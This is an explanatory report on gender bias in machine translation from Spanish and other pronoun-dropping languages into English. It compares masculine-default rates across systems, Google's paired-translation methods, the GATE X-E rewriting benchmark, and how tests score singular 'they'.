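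The neutrality items help to separate the masculine default from stereotypes. There is no stereotype about who buys a hat, yet Google Translate still wrote "he" in 68.17% of these items and "she" in 29.08%. GPT-4 wrote "he" in 49.87% and "she" in 32.35%. Most of the preference for men was therefore present without a stereotype, and the stereotyped topics added to it. The size of the addition depended on the topic:

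| Number of "he" for each "she" | Google Translate | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Interests associated with men | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Professional success | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Physical ability | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Traits associated with women | 2.8 | 1.5 |

"He" was more common even for topics such as kindness and baking. Employment statistics have little bearing on these items, because the source names one man and one woman and the pronoun could refer to either. The case for an even split between "he" and "she" is therefore strongest for these items.

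A model can split its pronouns evenly between "he" and "she" and still translate poorly. A version of NLLB with 600 million parameters wrote "he" in 47.18% of bias items and "she" in 46.27%, close to the ideal even split. On the reasoning items, which had a right answer, it chose the correct pronoun only 25% of the time and often left out the clause altogether. GPT-4 strongly preferred "he" but chose the correct pronoun in 89% of the reasoning items.

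The study's accuracy scores for the bias and neutrality items are much less informative than its pronoun counts, because only "one" is accepted as correct, as in "One won the game". A translator would more naturally write "One of them won the game". The study treats "they" as wrong to avoid confusion with the plural. GPT-4 scored about 2% on the Turkish bias items under this rule.

The researchers also trained mBART-50, an open translation model, on part of the data. It then used "one" in 93.37% of the bias items in the test set. Its accuracy over all item types was 87.6%, against 35.4% for GPT-4, but its general translation quality dropped slightly. The training may also help with only a narrow range of sentences. "One" works when two people have just been named, but "One works in a hospital" would be a wrong translation of "Trabaja en un hospital", because the English sentence is about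 people in general.

GPT-4 wrote most of the set's English sentences, and Google Translate drafted the foreign-language versions, which human annotators then corrected. Both systems were also among those tested. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so the figures don't describe the models of late 2026.

The sentences would not transfer easily to Spanish. After "Ana y Luis jugaban al ajedrez" (Ana and Luis were playing chess), a bare "Ganó" would not show who won, so a Spanish writer would probably name the winner or write "ella" or "él".

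### The masculine share in translation out of English

In March 2026, Manna and colleagues gave the name Prior Bias to the masculine share they found in Italian job titles after removing the gender cue from the English:

Prior Bias = masculine / (masculine + feminine)

The calculation excludes translations in which the program detects no gender. If 100 sentences yield 70 masculine translations, 12 feminine and 18 with no detectable gender, the masculine share is 70 out of 82, or 85%. The measure therefore gives no credit for neutral translations, and a model that began to rephrase half its sentences without gender could keep the same score.

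Llama 2 used the masculine in 85.3% of cases. TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 trained further on text that included translations, did so in 85.6%, and TowerInstruct, which was also trained to follow translation instructions, in 75.2%. Manna and colleagues concluded that this instruction training reduces the masculine default.

Their follow-up in November 2026, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, complicates that conclusion. It adds Spanish, French and German as target languages and a second family of models, built on Google's Gemma 2. The table below shows the results for English into Spanish, with accuracy on the pairs of "he" and "she" sentences in the last column.

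| English into Spanish | Masculine share without a cue | Both sentences of a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.6% | 16.4% |
| TowerInstruct (from Llama 2) | 77.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.4% | 20.4% |
| GemmaX2 (from Gemma 2) | 73.4% | 72.2% |
| TowerPlus (from Gemma 2) | 92.8% | 87.0% |

Training for translation made every model better at following stated gender cues, but it did not always weaken the masculine default. TowerPlus followed cues best and also had the strongest masculine default. ChatGPT also showed both traits in the Turkish test. How often a model uses "he" for sentences like "Trabaja en un hospital" therefore doesn't predict how it will translate a text about Ana, and a model that does well on texts about Ana may still have a strong default.

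These 2026 figures come from translation out of English, in which the system chooses between masculine and feminine forms of a noun. Spanish and Italian writers conventionally use the masculine form for a person of unknown gender, so a masculine job title is partly a matter of grammar. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which tested translation from Basque into languages with gendered nouns, attributes the excess of masculine forms to both their grammatical status and their frequency in training texts. It found that translations reflected the real division of jobs between men and women only to a limited extent and systematically overused masculine forms. English "he" is no longer as accepted as a neutral choice, so the shares of 85% and 93% are not estimates for Spanish into English. The closest published count for that direction seems to be Ferlito's, from systems trained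 on parliamentary speeches.

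## Offering two translations or a neutral one

When a program finds no gender cue in "Trabaja en un hospital", it can show one translation with "he" and another with "she", use "they", or ask the user whether the person is a man or a woman. Google Translate has offered paired translations since 2018, but apparently not for Spanish sentences translated into English.

### Google Translate's pairs

Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, announced that the service would give both feminine and masculine translations in two cases. Users who typed a single English word such as "surgeon" got both forms in French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. Users who typed a Turkish phrase or sentence got two English versions, so "o bir doktor" gave both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

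Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, explains how the Turkish sentences worked:

1. A classifier, trained on thousands of examples that people had labelled, decided whether the Turkish left the gender open.
2. If so, the translation model translated the sentence three times: with a marker for "male", with a marker for "female", and without a marker.
3. A filter compared the results and showed the pair only if the two versions differed in nothing but gender.

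The classifier was necessary because Turkish speakers drop pronouns. "Biliyor mu?" can mean "Does he know?" or "Does she know?", and it contains no pronoun that a program could search for. The Spanish "¿Lo sabe?" poses the same problem.

The filter was so strict that if one version had "really" where the other had "actually", users saw only the default translation, so they got a pair for only about 60% of the sentences that should have had one.

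In 2020 Google switched to a system that translates the sentence once and then rewrites the English into the other gender, so the rest of the wording stays the same (Johnson, 2020, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*). Google's engineers trained the rewriter on millions of sentence pairs, made by swapping the pronouns in ordinary English text. When a swap had two possible results, they used a language model to pick the more likely sentence. For example, "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I saw her car". The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

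Google used the new method to translate Turkish into English, and added Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. It also began to offer pairs of translations from English into Spanish, using the older three-step approach.

Johnson scored the change with a measure called bias reduction. A system is biased, in this sense, whenever it chooses a gender that the source leaves open:

bias reduction = (old rate of bias − new rate of bias) / old rate of bias

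If the share of sentences in which a system chooses a gender falls from 90% to 45%, the bias reduction is 50%. The new method reduced bias by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, and raised the reduction for Turkish from 60% to 95%. Johnson doesn't give the underlying rates. If Google Translate had originally chosen a gender in 90% of the Turkish sentences, it would have done so in 36% after 2018 and in 4.5% after 2020.

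### Why Spanish into English is missing

In all of these announcements, Spanish is only a language that Google translates into. As of June 2026, Google's help page describes pairs for single words in "several languages" and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, without naming the languages. There seems to be no public evidence that users get both versions of "Perdió su tren." *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (Microsoft, 2023) describes similar pairs, again for English into Spanish. Google's most recent relevant change adds alternative translations and a button for follow-up questions. Sheets (2026) announced it in February in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, which presents it as help with idioms and tone and does not mention gender.

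A likely reason for the gap is that the 2020 method relies on an assumption that fails for Spanish. Finnish, Hungarian, Persian and Turkish have no gendered pronouns, so when the English has "he" and no other gendered word, the translation program almost certainly added the gender. The rewriter can then swap the pronoun without checking the source. But a Spanish adjective can show the gender of a dropped subject. "He is tired" may come from the masculine "Está cansado", and offering "She is tired" would then get the gender wrong. A Spanish version would have to look for gender cues in the source sentence and in earlier ones, because "Perdió su tren" needs only one translation if the text has just mentioned Ana.

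Possessives add more combinations. "Conoce a su madre" can mean that he knows his mother, that she knows her mother, that he knows her mother or that she knows his. Offering one masculine and one feminine translation covers only the first two. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, deals with the same problem in translation from English into Spanish. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish translations, since either person can be a man or a woman, and a sentence with *n* people of unknown gender has 2ⁿ. The study's model writes a single translation with both forms at each point that depends on gender, such as "el jefe / la jefa", and links each point to the person it refers to. The user can then choose a gender for each person, and the program changes all the linked words together.

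### Rewriting a translation, and scoring the result

The largest public test of rewriting into English is GATE X-E, which a team at Microsoft built. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *GATE X-E*, collected 5,828 sentences in Turkish, Persian, Finnish and Hungarian from sources such as film subtitles, TED talks and parliamentary debates. Each has a human English translation with at least one gendered word. Where the source leaves a person's gender open, native speakers of the source language added feminine, masculine and neutral versions. One Turkish sentence has these three:

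- Her father left her the car in his will.
- His father left him the car in his will.
- Their father left them the car in his will.

The last "his" never changes because it refers to the father. A Spanish version, "Su padre le dejó el coche en su testamento", would be just as hard, since neither "su" nor "le" shows gender.

In each language, between 20% and 27% of the sentences are negative examples, which a good rewriter leaves unchanged because the source already states the gender of everyone whose gender the English shows.

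Rarrick and colleagues gave GPT-4 each source sentence with its translation and asked for an all-female, an all-male and an all-neutral version. They counted a rewrite as correct only if it matched the human version exactly. Changes this small would hardly affect a BLEU score.

| Exact matches | "He" to "she", only pronouns change | "He" to "she", sentence has gendered nouns | Negative example left alone |
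|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96% | 60% | 87% |
| Finnish | 97% | 54% | 89% |
| Hungarian | 96% | 68% | 84% |
| Persian | 99% | 68% | 54% |

Sentences in which only pronouns change are easy because the program doesn't need to know which person each pronoun refers to. To make everyone in "She gave her her umbrella" male, it replaces every pronoun, giving "He gave him his umbrella". *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the study, showed that even GPT-3.5 could do this without seeing the source sentence. The model first rewrote the sentence with "they", which shows whether "her" should become "him" or "his", because the neutral forms "them" and "their" differ. Simple rules then produced the masculine and feminine versions, 98 to 99.5% of which were correct.

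When the English contains a gendered noun such as "sister", the program must compare it with the source and work out which pronouns refer to the sister. "He asked his sister if she would visit" can translate two Turkish sentences, one with "kardeş" (sibling) and one with "kız kardeş" (sister). If the source has "kardeş", "sister" can become "brother", and "she" must then become "he". If it has "kız kardeş", both words have to stay.

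Exact matching makes the results for nouns look somewhat worse than they are. For example, it counts "Ms. Müller" as an error if the human version has "Mrs. Müller". But most of the errors in Turkish were real. A native speaker reviewed the 427 errors in masculine and feminine rewrites with gendered nouns and found that 55.5% were nouns that GPT-4 should have changed but didn't, and 37.5% were pronoun errors.

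Spanish is not in the test, and its sentences would fit awkwardly into these two groups. "She is tired" looks easy because its only gendered word is a pronoun, but the rewriter would have to use "cansada" in the Spanish to determine that nothing should change. The 96 to 99% is therefore too high for Spanish. GATE X-E also doesn't count names as evidence of gender, so by its rules a sentence about Ana should still get a version with "his". Tests that do count names would mark that version as wrong.

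### What "they" does to the scores

Whether "they" is a good translation depends on whether the source marks gender. For "Trabaja en un hospital" without context, "They work in a hospital" is acceptable and adds no gender. For "Está cansada", "They are tired" is not false, but it omits that the person is a woman. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* applies the same distinction to translation out of English, treating neutral wording as appropriate where gender is unknown or irrelevant and gendered wording as justified where the source marks it.

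"They" can also mislead readers about how many people are meant. Stella's sentence about Marie Curie, "Recibió el Premio Nobel en 1903 y en 1911", has a singular verb, so it refers to one person. In a text that also mentions Pierre, "They received the Nobel Prize in 1903 and in 1911" would seem to refer to both of them. The couple shared the 1903 prize, but Pierre was dead by 1911.

Ye and Arnold (2026), in *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure*, measured this confusion. They told 81 American students that a character named Alex uses "they", then played them stories such as "Liz handed the menu to Alex. Then they ordered some wine." Students who had just heard 24 stories in which "they" meant Alex alone chose that reading 53% of the time. Those who had heard "they" used for two people chose it 27% of the time. The stories always included a second person, so "they" is probably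 clearer in a text about one person, but many Spanish passages with a dropped subject mention somebody else.

The possessive "su" is also difficult to score because it can mean plural "their". "Their train" may show either that a program left the owner's gender open or that it wrongly translated "su" as plural, and a program that scans for pronouns can't distinguish the two. Rarrick and colleagues did not use translations that already contained a neutral form as starting points for rewriting, because singular and plural "they" are hard to tell apart.

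Other tests handle "they" inconsistently. The Turkish subtitle study and *Translate With Care* counted it as wrong even where the gender was unknown. Robinson and colleagues give no rule for "they" in MiTTenS. In a test with 100 sentences about women and 100 about men, all with a clear cue, how the test scores "they" can decide whether a system that always writes "they" looks better than one that tries to use the cue.

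| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Women: "she" / "he" / "they" | 0 / 0 / 100 | 90 / 8 / 2 |
| Men: "he" / "she" / "they" | 0 / 0 / 100 | 97 / 1 / 2 |
| Gender gap | 0 points | 7 points |
| Accuracy if "they" counts as wrong | 0% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy if "they" counts as right | 100% | 95.5% |

System A has no gender gap under either rule. If "they" counts as right, it also has the higher accuracy, even though it loses the gender of all 200 people. It would also pass Google's check for over-triggering, since "they" is a normal English pronoun for a rock band. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and neutral translations for each gender, and separating sentences with a cue from those without one, would fix this.

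In GATE X-E, GPT-4 made a milder version of system A's mistake. Asked for a neutral version of "the man has something under his coat", it wrote "their coat", although the man's gender is clear from the source. The change makes the coat seem to belong to somebody else, and Rarrick and colleagues counted it as an error. If they had accepted such changes, GPT-4's score for leaving negative examples unchanged in the neutral version would have risen from 53–88%, depending on the language, to 91–95%.

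### Who can choose?

Paired translations suit a person who types a sentence and knows whom it is about. The pair also shows other readers that the source doesn't state the gender. Paired translations work less well for long texts, which can require many choices, and for software that needs a single output. In 2020, a user asked how to get both versions through Google's translation API, which lets other programs request translations. The answer in *How can I get both gender specific translations?* was that the API didn't support them. Researchers who test a system through an API may therefore measure different output from what website visitors see.

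*Google Translate versus gender bias* criticizes Google for showing pairs only for simple sentences and for labeling them "masculine" and "feminine" without indicating which person the labels apply to. It was written by the developer of Fairslator, a tool that corrects other systems' translations by asking users questions such as "Who is the doctor? A man or a woman?" The developer is not neutral and hasn't run a systematic comparison, but the complaint about labels is fair for any sentence that mentions two people.

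In March 2025 DeepL introduced Clarify, a feature that asks users about gender, idioms and other unclear points, as The Star reported in *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). In May 2026 DeepL's product page, *Clarify*, still mentioned only translation between English and German. Asking gives the most exact translation when the user knows the answer, as a woman translating her own biography does. An employer reading a reference letter about a stranger can't answer the question, and would do better with "they".

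"They" needs no input from anyone and works in a text of any length. Readers also seem to take it as neutral. In a study reported in *Beyond She and He*, people read descriptions of scholarship applicants called "they" and then picked a matching photograph, and their choices were spread about evenly over people of different gender expression. But some people object to it. In a study cited in the review *What do they mean?*, 97% of transgender participants accepted non-binary pronouns, while 39% of cisgender men rejected "they".

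If a system offers only "he" and "she", both may be wrong for a non-binary person. Google left non-binary gender out of its first pairs in 2018, and Garg and colleagues cover only masculine and feminine grammatical forms. The Spanish "Perdió su tren." fits a person of any gender, so a translator who writes "he" or "she" adds a claim that the Spanish doesn't make. Some people use the newer pronoun "elle" to mark a non-binary person, and "they" is then usually the faithful translation. *What about “em”?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) reports that commercial translation systems fail to handle newer English pronouns such as "em". But using "they" for everyone would not serve all transgender people, because if a text calls a transgender woman "ella" throughout, "they" removes the gender that she and the writer chose to state.
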